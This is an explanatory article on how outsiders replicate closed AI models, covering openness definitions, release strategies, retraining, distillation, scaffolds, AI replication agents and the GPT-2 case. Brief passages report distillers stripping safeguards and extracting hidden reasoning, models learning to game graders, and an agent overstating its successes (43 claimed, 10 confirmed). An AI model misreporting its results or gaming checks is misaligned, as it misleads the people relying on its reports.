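# Open-weight replication of specialised closed AI models and its bearing on release decisions

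## What counts as replicating a closed model's capability?

In open-weight replication, outsiders rebuild a skill that an AI developer has kept inside a model nobody else can download. The skill is usually specialised, such as predicting protein shapes, cloning a voice or finding security flaws in software. The developer keeps the model to itself or opens it only to selected users, sometimes because the skill could do harm. Other groups then try to reproduce the skill using published papers, public data and freely downloadable models. Outsiders have tried this with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in steps during 2019; AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of how biological molecules fit together; and Claude Mythos, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected users.

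People use "replication" for achievements that differ widely in difficulty. A successful copy may be an argument against withholding the original at all, but that depends on what the copy can do.

### Weights, training and openness

An AI model of the current kind consists of a large set of numbers, the weights, and code that does arithmetic with them. The architecture, meaning the layout of that arithmetic, fixes how many weights there are. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, do the count for the smallest version of GPT-2. It has a vocabulary of V = 50,257 word pieces, reads up to P = 1,024 of them at once, represents each by E = 768 numbers, and passes them through L = 12 blocks of layers:

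$$W = E(V+P) + L(12E^2+13E) + 2E = 124{,}439{,}808$$

Anyone who knows those four figures and the general design can do this calculation, but it doesn't reveal the values of the 124 million weights. Those come from training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's output fits the training examples better.

Training has two main stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training on very large general collections of text, images or sound uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then gives the model particular skills or behaviour, for instance through further training on radiological images. Post-training takes far less computing but a lot of human labour.

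An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People can run it on their own machines, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. A model is closed if the developer keeps the weights, even if the public can use it through a website.

"Open source" is a stricter label, though companies often use it for any model with downloadable weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This last requirement is close to a replication test, and most well-known open models fail it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently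 Asked Questions* lists EleutherAI's Pythia and Google's T5 among the models that passed a trial assessment by its volunteers, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not pass. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds the required data recipe in none of them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) criticises the loose use of "open" because people who download such models get the finished product but no means of making it again.

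Some critics think even the Open Source Initiative's definition is too lax, because it lets developers describe their training data without sharing them. Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that the training data are a neural network's source code, so a definition that permits secret data makes no sense. The Initiative replies that medical records and much other data cannot legally be shared, and that even a system's creators struggle to repeat its training reliably. If the original team cannot count on getting the same model twice, outsiders cannot be expected to reproduce its exact weights. A replica is better understood as a system that outsiders build to do what a closed model does, without having that model's weights.

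### What developers release, and why they hold back

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options for releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and later writers have mostly refined that scale. Five release options matter for replication because each gives outsiders different material to work with.

| Release choice | What outsiders can do | What a replicator has to work from |
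|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | Read whatever the developer publishes | Papers and showcased outputs |
| Restricted access | Use the model through a controlled service, if the developer approves them | The same, plus approved users' reports |
| Public hosted service | Send the model requests, free or for a fee | The model's answers, within the developer's limits |
| Staged release | Get more of the model, or get it in larger numbers, at each step | Early versions, while later ones stay closed |
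| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | The model itself, so nobody needs a replica |

Google did not release its image generator Imagen when it announced it, while Midjourney offers its image generator as a public hosted service. A staged release follows a schedule, as when OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The research literature often calls restricted access "structured access", which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to Shevlane and describes as access through an interface that lets the developer enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke permission. This control is imperfect because, as Solaiman points out, approved users can share a screen or a password. Users who are allowed to download the weights can also send the files to others.

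Developers seldom have a single reason for withholding. When OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's size, hardware or training data, its technical report, as quoted by Stoltz and colleagues, cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Bucknall and Trager, in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, likewise say that developers restrict access to leading models because of both commercial concerns and fear of misuse. Legal risk can be another reason. EleutherAI, a non-profit devoted to open models, no longer offers direct downloads of The Pile, its 825-gibibyte collection of training text, because of copyright problems. A hospital or company may also be legally allowed to train on its records but not to publish them.

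A replica affects each of these motives differently. If the developer wants to keep a dangerous skill away from certain people, a copy undercuts that aim to the extent that those people can obtain it and it does the dangerous part well. A copy that performs well only on harmless examples leaves the original concern in place. The danger that a release adds to what people can already do with other tools is usually called marginal risk. The threshold is lower for commercial motives, since customers may settle for something slightly worse and much cheaper. But lost sales give a company no reason to publish its weights, and may make it guard them more closely. Legal exposure hardly changes, because the patient records a developer trained on are just as private after a rival has trained on different ones.

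A working copy can remove the safety reason for withholding a model, but the developer may keep withholding it for business reasons, perhaps while still citing safety.

### Four achievements under one name

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines "reproducibility" as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" as getting consistent results on the same question with newly gathered data. By these definitions, outsiders without the developer's data and code can only replicate a closed model, not reproduce it. According to the report, the outcome of a replication is often better expressed as a degree than as a pass or a fail.

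An invented case shows how many things "replicating" a model can mean. A company has a closed model, Heron, that takes the structure of a candidate drug and predicts whether it will damage the liver. The company's paper outlines the training method but omits the data and some of the architecture. It reports that Heron classifies 91 percent of compounds correctly on a public test of 1,000. It also describes five compounds that had passed animal trials but that Heron flagged, and that later injured patients. Four groups announce that they have replicated Heron.

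One group retrains from the published method. It makes its own choices where the paper omits details, gathers public toxicity records, trains a network from scratch and tests it on compounds that were not in the training data. Good results would show that outsiders can use the method to build a model with this skill without the company's data. This is the strongest evidence any of the four could produce about how to make such a model. It does not show that the new model equals Heron, because the group cannot run Heron on compounds of its own choosing. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because the company's method might be sound and the fault could lie in the data, a wrong guess about the architecture or too little training.

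Another group gives an open-weight model some post-training on chemistry and matches the score, getting 91 percent on the same 1,000 compounds. Each model is wrong on 90 compounds, but not necessarily the same 90. If none of the errors overlap, the models disagree on 180 compounds, nearly a fifth of the test. Sampling error on a score like this is about 0.9 percentage points, so a one-point lead for either model would mean little.

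The test may also have leaked. Public test questions end up in the text collections used for pre-training, and a model can then recall answers without having the skill. Stoltz and colleagues cite a check in which a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family could complete the wording of 223 questions from GSM8K, a popular mathematics test. They also warn about weak comparisons. Of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solved a class of equations faster than standard numerical methods, 60 had understated how well the standard methods did. A replicator who re-runs the closed model with poor settings can likewise make the copy look better by comparison. A matched score on a fresh test that neither side has seen would still be good evidence of ability, and it might be more useful than a faithful retraining to somebody who only wants to know what the copy can do.

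Reproducing selected outputs is a much weaker form of replication. Here the group gives the five famous compounds to a small open-weight model, which flags all five as toxic. But a program that answered "toxic" to everything would do the same, so the result means little until the group reports how its model treats harmless compounds. And if the company found the five by screening 50,000 candidates, then the search was most of the achievement, and the group skipped it by taking the compounds from the paper.

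The developer's own evidence has the same defect. Solaiman notes that developers can cherry-pick demonstrations of unreleased systems, for example by showing an image generator's work only on animals and human silhouettes. If Heron's owner had justified restricting it by citing only those five compounds, the group's result would weaken that justification but would not establish that anyone had matched Heron.

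The last group writes code for the architecture it believes Heron uses and publishes that code without trained weights. Until the network is trained, its weights are random and its predictions about livers are worthless. The group has shown that such a network can be written, but not that Heron is built that way or that training the network would produce the same skill.

In *OpenMythos*, Gomez (2026) published code for what he supposes is the design of Claude Mythos, in which the network runs one block of layers many times before it answers. The code includes settings for models of one billion to one trillion weights and a script for training a three-billion-weight version. Its disclaimer attributes the whole to "publicly available research and speculation". Gomez infers that Mythos is probably looped because it handles problems with many steps well, as looped networks ought to. Different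 post-training could account for the same behaviour. Someone who trained the model at full scale would learn something about looped networks but still not know what Anthropic had built.

### Who builds the copies, and who pays

*OpenMythos* also describes itself as "community-driven", but its citation names one author. People often use the word "community" this loosely. It fits a project in which volunteers, or researchers from many institutions, do the work and share control of it. BigScience qualifies, since Solaiman counts more than 1,000 researchers and over 30 working groups behind its language model BLOOM. Stoltz and colleagues nevertheless list BLOOM under Hugging Face, a company. EleutherAI began as a loose collective and is now a non-profit.

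Other builders of open models include university laboratories, research institutes such as the Allen Institute for AI, state-backed programmes in Switzerland and Abu Dhabi, start-ups such as Zyphra, and very large firms such as Meta and Alibaba. These are not communities in any useful sense, though they often build on one another's work. Meta, for example, trained its downloadable OPT-175B on public datasets that other organisations had assembled.

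How much a replication shows about what others could do depends on who did it. If a firm with its own data centres matches a closed model in a few months, a regulator learns very little about whether ten people with rented chips could do the same. A firm that keeps its copy closed becomes a competitor without giving anyone else the capability. Publishing the weights would let those ten people skip most of the work.

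Cost figures need the same care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a figure of roughly $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, on the outputs of R1, a stronger reasoning model from the same company. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The figure excludes the cost of pre-training V3 and of making R1. Running a large model also costs money. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model being available and being accessible, and estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight high-end graphics processors at about $25,000 each. Buying eight would cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity, although renting lowers the upfront cost.

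In the Heron case, checking five known compounds might take an afternoon and a few dollars, and guessing the architecture might take a few evenings. Neither indicates how much retraining the model would cost. The cost of matching the test score falls somewhere in between. The group that did so may have spent only a few thousand dollars, but it started from an open-weight model on which another organisation had spent vastly more, and from liver data that public laboratories had already paid to collect. The group's own spending is the relevant figure for predicting how soon the next copy will appear, since the open-weight model is already out and nobody has to pay for it again. It is far too low a figure for judging whether outsiders could have matched the score without a large developer giving its weights away.

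## How do outsiders rebuild a capability without the original weights?

Outsiders can start from a published method, an open-weight model, the closed model's answers, or an existing general model that lacks only the right tools. Each starting point leads to a different procedure, with different costs and ways of failing. Projects often combine them, for instance by training an open-weight model on a closed model's answers and then building software around the result.

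### Retraining from a published method

Outsiders work from a paper, publicly available training data and a good deal of computing power. They write their own code, train a network from scratch and compare it with whatever results the developer published. The best-documented example is the board game Go, which is an unusually easy case because a Go program can make its own training data by playing against itself.

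In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength without studying human games, and its successor AlphaZero did comparably well in chess and shogi. DeepMind described the method in papers but did not release the trained networks. The network takes a board position and produces a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates who will win. A search program uses both to explore possible continuations, and the moves it settles on are usually better than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the weights so that the next first guess is closer to the search's choice, and the estimate closer to the game's actual result. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, writes the quantity that training minimises as

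$$L = -\sum_m \pi(m)\log\hat\pi(m) \;-\; c_g\sum_r z(r)\log\hat z(r) \;+\; c_{L2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here π(m) is the share of the search that went to move m, z(r) is 1 for the result that occurred and 0 for the other, and the hats mark the network's predictions. The constant c_g sets how much the result counts relative to the moves, and the last term keeps the weights θ from growing large. A competent team with this formula, the rules of Go and a description of the search has most of what it needs to rebuild the capability.

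Several teams tried to replicate closed Go systems without the original weights. Facebook built ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero was a community project whose contributors donated time on their graphics processors (GPUs) to replicate AlphaZero's approach, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). David Wu, at the trading firm Jane Street, built KataGo.

| Program | Who trained it | Hardware and time | Total computing |
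|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | DeepMind | 5,000 TPUs (Google's own AI chips) for several days | About 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook | 2,000 V100 GPUs for 13 to 14 days | About 74 GPU-years |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers | Donated GPUs over several years | At least ten times KataGo's for similar strength, by Wu's estimate |
| KataGo | Wu | About 27 V100 GPUs for 19 days | About 1.4 GPU-years |

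KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo's final model with about a fiftieth of the compute. If a V100 GPU rented for a dollar an hour, KataGo's run would have cost about $12,000 and ELF's about $650,000.

KataGo needed less computing partly because it used search time more efficiently. A finished game yields only one result to learn from, however long the program searches on each move, so KataGo searched thoroughly on a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, which let it finish more games. Wu also trained the network to predict who would own each point of the board at the end, because the result alone doesn't show which part of the board caused a loss. DeepMind had deliberately avoided such Go-specific help. KataGo therefore replicates AlphaZero's skill more than its method, and its changes don't automatically carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo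 as its closest precedent but warns that the best way to divide up the computing may differ between Go and chess.

Outsiders could not play against AlphaZero, so Wu measured KataGo against ELF, another replica. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that ELF had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, so the claim that KataGo is superhuman is well supported, but this does not establish that KataGo equals AlphaZero. The same paper describes opponents trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses and suggests that the attack could in principle work on any program trained in AlphaZero's style, though nobody outside DeepMind could check whether AlphaZero itself had the same weaknesses.

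Most retraining projects don't have Go's advantages: a full description of the method, unlimited free data and an unambiguous test. When they fail, it is usually because the paper leaves out some detail. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) cites a long-running effort to replicate machine-learning papers without using the authors' code, which succeeded on 162 of 255. The researchers who wrote those papers presumably wanted readers to understand them, but a company that wants to keep its lead will leave out more.

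### Post-training an open-weight model

Outsiders can avoid the cost of pre-training by starting from an open-weight model. The model must already have some related ability, and the outsiders need a collection of tasks and a way to grade attempts. The simplest procedure is to train the model on worked examples. If a computer can check the answers, the outsiders can then use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts each task many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If the task is finding security flaws, the program might run the model's attack against deliberately vulnerable software to see whether it works.

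The procedure stalls if the starting model is too weak. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each task. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries, more than 98 percent of tasks will produce no successes, and training will have nothing to reinforce on them. At a success rate of one in five, about 97 percent of tasks will produce at least one success. The open-weight model must therefore already succeed reasonably often, or somebody has to write easier tasks that lead up to the hard ones.

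The other common problem is a bad grading program, because the model may learn to score well without doing the task. Some skills can't be graded quickly or easily by any program. A program can test an exploit in seconds, but finding out whether a drug harms the liver takes a clinical trial.

Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, argues that this route explains the jump in Mythos's ability to attack computer systems. Cybersecurity has plenty of varied tasks with checkable results, so Millidge thinks the scarce inputs are well-designed practice environments and good fine-tuning data, more than computing power. If so, open projects might soon achieve the same jump. Millidge is outside Anthropic and infers this from benchmark results, and also thinks that Anthropic pre-trained Mythos at a significantly larger scale than earlier models. Both explanations can be true, since the specialised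 training may be easy to copy and still work much better on a base model that few outsiders can match.

### Distilling the closed model's answers

In distillation, the closed model supplies the training data. The outsiders write or collect prompts, send them to the closed model (the teacher), discard bad answers, and train their own model (the student) on the remaining answers. They need access to the teacher and a student capable of learning from it, but they don't need to know how the developer made the teacher.

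How much outsiders can learn from each answer depends on what the developer exposes. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation* and similar papers distinguish black-box distillation, which uses only the teacher model's text, from white-box distillation, which also uses its output probabilities.

 

With text alone, training raises the probability q that the student gives to each word piece y_t the teacher actually wrote, after the prompt x and the preceding text:

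$$L_{\text{black}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

With the teacher's probabilities p, training can match the student to the whole spread of words v that the teacher considered at each step:

$$L_{\text{white}} = -\sum_t \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log q(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The white-box version carries more information per answer, but outsiders working on a closed model usually have only the text.

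In 2023 many people believed that outsiders could reproduce a closed model's abilities by training on its answers. Small open models trained this way on ChatGPT's output seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT, and the developers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion weights respectively, on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. For broad imitation, they gathered ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. For imitation of a single task, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, modelled on the Natural Questions test.

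Crowd workers compared ChatGPT's answers with those of models trained to imitate it across a broad range of tasks. Without knowing which was which, they rated about 70 percent of the imitators' answers as equal or better. The raters were mostly not experts and couldn't easily tell a confident wrong answer from a right one. On tests of knowledge and coding, the imitators did no better than before the training, and sometimes did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also did so 13 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the most heavily trained imitator and 83 percent for ChatGPT itself when it answered a second time.

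Copying the single task worked much better than broad imitation. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before any imitation, 15 after broad imitation and 27 after training on the 6,000 questions. ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow training closed about two-thirds of the gap. It closed about a third of the gap for the 7-billion-parameter model, which rose from 17 to 22.

Gudibande and colleagues explain the difference by where a model's knowledge comes from. Pre-training supplies nearly all of it, and a small amount of further training mostly teaches the model to draw on what it already has. Six thousand examples can cover one kind of question fairly densely but not everything ChatGPT does, and broad imitation requires the student to behave like the teacher on countless prompts outside the training data. Using a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation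 data. This makes it hard to copy a general assistant cheaply, but it is rather encouraging for anyone who wants to copy one specialised skill.

The study is also old, and its methods were simple. Its imitators learned from finished answers, whereas later models have often learned from the teacher's written-out reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on reasoning from three commercial models. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, compared with 3 percent when it trained only on questions and answers. On MATH, a harder test, it scored between 12 and 16 percent after training on reasoning and 11 percent after training only on questions and answers. Before training, the model failed more than 99 percent of the GSM8K problems, probably because it got the format wrong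 as well as the mathematics, so the jump on that test likely overstates how much mathematics it learned.

A stronger teacher doesn't always help, because small students often struggle to absorb long reasoning from much stronger models. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) tries to address this by taking the student into account while the teacher generates its reasoning. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes testing this directly by showing the student part of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish the rest. If it rarely can, that solution is poor teaching material for that student, even though every step is right.

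### How much does distillation explain?

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In an advisory quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called the practice "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They alleged that Moonshot alone drew on 18 American models, including Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced commercial model. They also alleged that the companies spread their requests over many accounts and resellers, and used prompts that got models to write out reasoning their developers meant to hide.

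The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) adds that the agencies dispute DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million because it omits the cost of data obtained this way. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange averaged a thousand word pieces, the total would be about 16 billion, roughly a hundred times the largest dataset in the Berkeley study. Gudibande and colleagues had said that broad imitation would take an enormous and far more varied collection of answers. They doubted that anyone would find this worthwhile, but some companies apparently did.

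Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US ones. A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

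If accurate, the allegations establish that the companies collected and used the answers. Showing that distillation was the main cause would require comparing two versions of a model, trained alike except that one had no American outputs, and the published accounts of the dispute contain no such comparison. Even the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, conceded in a White House memorandum in April that the copies do not have the full capabilities of the originals, as reported in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also argues, in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that distilled abilities may not hold up as companies get better at detecting and blocking the practice.

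Blocking access to American services may matter less than it once did. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert points out that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to act as teachers themselves, which removes the need to query Claude or GPT. An open-weight teacher may have learned from a closed model earlier. If so, it passes on the closed model's skill without the transfer appearing in Anthropic's or OpenAI's logs.

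A replicated model may or may not inherit the original's safeguards. The Berkeley imitation models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they learned to refuse the same requests. But whoever assembles the dataset can delete the refusals, and the White House, in its memorandum, accuses the distillers of deliberately removing protections.

Distillation requires the teacher model's answers, so outsiders cannot distil a model that only the company can query. Restricting access to approved users leaves some risk that they will distil the model, and a public service leaves much more. Hiding the teacher's reasoning helps only partly, since *The Distillation Game* finds that student models still learn something from summaries of it.

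### Building a scaffold around existing models

Some closed products consist of a general model plus software that lets it act. Outsiders can rebuild these by writing a scaffold, without changing any model's weights. The scaffold is a loop that prompts a model for the next action, carries out that action with a search engine or another tool, returns the result to the model and repeats until the model produces an answer. The work takes days instead of months, and the main running cost is the fee for each request to the model.

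Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* describes a 24-hour attempt by the company's staff in February 2025 to reproduce OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. They made the attempt because OpenAI had disclosed little about the software around the model. They started from smolagents, a library Hugging Face was already building, so the 24 hours do not include all the work. Their agent wrote each action as a short program instead of filling in a structured form, which reduced the number of steps by about 30 percent, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities*.

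*Agents Go Deep* reports that Hugging Face's copy of OpenAI's Deep Research scored 55.15 percent on GAIA, a set of questions that are hard to answer without tools. The original scored 67.36 percent. The result is impressive for a day's work, but the copy ran on o1, another closed OpenAI model. Aymeric Roucher of Hugging Face had also tried the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and found that o1 worked best, according to *Hugging Face Clones OpenAI's Deep Research in 24 Hours*. Users could swap in an open model, at some loss of quality. So the scaffold was open, but the project still depended on OpenAI for the model.

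GPT-4o without a scaffold scored about 29 percent on the same questions. The scaffolded system scored 26 points higher, but it also used a different model, so the scaffold may not account for the whole gain. The remaining gap to OpenAI's score probably exists because none of the copies had o3, the model inside Deep Research, as TechCrunch pointed out at the time (quoted in the discussion thread *Open Deep Research*, 2025). OpenAI had trained its model for the job, and Hugging Face had not attempted that training. A scaffold can bring out abilities a model already has, as when security companies such as AISLE use one to look for software flaws, but it can't supply abilities the model lacks.

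Open research agents no longer need to rely on a closed model. In tests that Salunkhe and colleagues published in September 2026, the best of four agents at reproducing scientific papers ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, in a deliberately plain scaffold. It did better overall than Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's hosted model. The tests left out the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the result can't be compared with the GAIA scores because reproducing experiments is a different task from searching the web.

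### What stands in the way

Private training data hinders retraining from a paper more than it hinders distillation. Outsiders who retrain may be stuck if the developer used hospital records or a laboratory's unpublished measurements. Distillation can get around this because the original model's answers carry some of what it learned from the private data. Gudibande and colleagues therefore think a company is easier to imitate if its only advantage is a private fine-tuning dataset, applied to a model anyone can get, than if it has a much stronger base model. Withholding a specialised model protects the value of the private data better than selling access to the model while keeping the data secret.

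Missing details make replication harder even when nobody is deliberately hiding them. When Salunkhe and colleagues assembled 100 recent papers, they could take the computing requirement directly from the text of only 20 and had to estimate the rest. In seven papers, the settings in the released files differed from those in the text. Someone replicating a closed model has to find such settings by trial and error, and each wrong guess wastes a training run.

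Outsiders need enough computing power for the final training run and for all the failed runs before it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. A clever method can cut the computing needed fifty-fold, as KataGo's did, but DeepMind and Facebook had already spent heavily to establish that the approach worked and roughly how large the network had to be.

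Without access to the original, the group that retrained Heron couldn't show that its model was equal. Lack of access also makes a model harder to rebuild, because outsiders can't check their guesses along the way. MirrorCode, an experiment that Salunkhe and colleagues describe, shows how access helps. In it, AI agents rebuild whole computer programs without seeing the code, but they can query the original as often as they like and check each piece as they go. An outsider copying a publicly hosted model is in roughly this position, while one copying an unreleased model has nothing to query.

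### AI agents as replicators

Much of the work of replication is reading a paper, writing code, fixing errors and running experiments, and AI agents increasingly do this work. PaperBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, tests how well agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code. The best agent in the original tests earned 21 percent of the available marks.

The more recent *RECLAIM* tests whether agents can reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Where the authors had released code, data and weights, the best agent reproduced 41 percent of the results. The best rate fell to 27 percent where the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model, and to 15 percent where there was no code. The last case is closest to rebuilding a closed model, although the data were still public and each experiment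 was small enough to run in 96 hours on one high-end GPU.

The agents seldom ran out of compute. Failed attempts used an average of 29 percent of their compute budget. The most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 attempts, was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The agents' own reports were also unreliable. The agent running on MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the graders confirmed 10.

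These figures probably understate what the best agents can do, since Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money and gave each agent one attempt per paper. Guidance also helps. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes an agent that had to turn each claim in a paper into a target and record evidence for every target before finishing. In twelve runs on four papers, it matched all 158 targets. But the sample is small, and different runs divided the same paper into different targets, so the perfect score partly reflects how the agent defined its targets.

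Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a larger effort, in which people steered the agents. Over 19 days in 2026, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers from another machine-learning conference. Automated judging found that at least one claim was verified in 51 percent of the papers and that 266 papers, or 12 percent, were fully reproduced. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Results were worse outside machine learning. In *PRBench* (2026), which uses 30 tasks from published physics research, the best agent scored 34 percent and no agent reproduced a paper from start to finish.

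Agents already make reproduction much cheaper. An attempt in *RECLAIM* cost $12.21 on average, with 78 percent going to GPUs and less than $3 to the agent's own work. Including failed attempts, each confirmed reproduction cost $66. For papers without code, only about 10 percent of attempts across all four agents succeeded, so each reproduction would cost about $120 if those attempts cost the same as the others. A few hours of a human engineer's time would cost more than that.

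Cheap labour helps most with building scaffolds, writing practice tasks for post-training, and filling gaps in a published method by trying many possibilities. It does little about private data, and it doesn't make a large training run cheaper unless the agents find a better method, as Wu did for Go. As labour costs fall, GPUs make up a larger share of the total cost.

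## What did the replication of GPT-2 do to its staged release?

In August 2019, two master's students published their own version of GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest model. Both sides explained their reasons publicly at the time, so OpenAI's goals for the delay can be compared with the effects of the copy.

### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue almost any opening passage in fluent English. On familiar topics, about half its attempts were reasonable. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It published a paper and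 the smallest version of the model, but withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions.

OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-2 announcement that some researchers could reproduce and publish its results. It claimed only that withholding the full model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. Any assessment of the delay should start from that fairly modest aim.

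| Date in 2019 | Version released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | The paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; partners got the two larger models |
| 20 August | 774 million | A six-month review and a model agreement for sharing with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Code and a detector for GPT-2's text |

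(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

The prospect of replication affected the schedule before anyone had published a copy. When OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, it said that many others could already train a similar model, and it listed the likelihood and timing of replication among the factors it had considered.

### How two students built OpenGPT-2

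Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen were computer science students at Brown University when they published their 1.5-billion-weight model, within days of OpenAI's August release. Neither had worked on language models before, according to *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues.

Gokaslan and Cohen's main job was to rebuild the training data. OpenAI had said it collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, but had given few details of how it cleaned them. The students took an archive of Reddit posts, extracted every link with more than three upvotes, and downloaded the pages. They discarded videos, PDFs and other unsuitable files, and removed Wikipedia because many language tests draw on it. They then extracted the text, kept only the English, deleted near-duplicates and dropped any document shorter than 128 tokens (word pieces). The result, which they called OpenWebText, differed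 from OpenAI's collection. A sample OpenAI had released contained documents as short as 40 tokens and none longer than 1,024, whereas OpenWebText had no upper limit. The students asked GPT-2's developers for clarification several times but did not get it.

The students took their training code from Grover, a GPT-2-style model built by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Most of Grover's settings worked with little change. Grover's developers had followed OpenAI's example and withheld their largest models, but their code gave the students a tested way to train a model of that size. Publishing the code probably helped the replication more than any detail in OpenAI's paper.

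Google supplied the computing for the replication free through a research programme. It would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, though Gokaslan and colleagues point out that slower training would have cost less.

They compared their model with GPT-2 by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. If the model gives probability q to each of the N tokens that actually come next, then

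$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log q(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Gokaslan and colleagues report perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried. This is good evidence that the copy had learned about as much about English as GPT-2 had, but weaker evidence about whether readers would believe its text, which was OpenAI's concern.

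The students gave two main reasons for publishing. First, they argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and that if two newcomers could copy it, many others could too. Second, they cited the Grover team's finding that large text generators are valuable for detecting generated text, and argued that releasing one would therefore help defenders.

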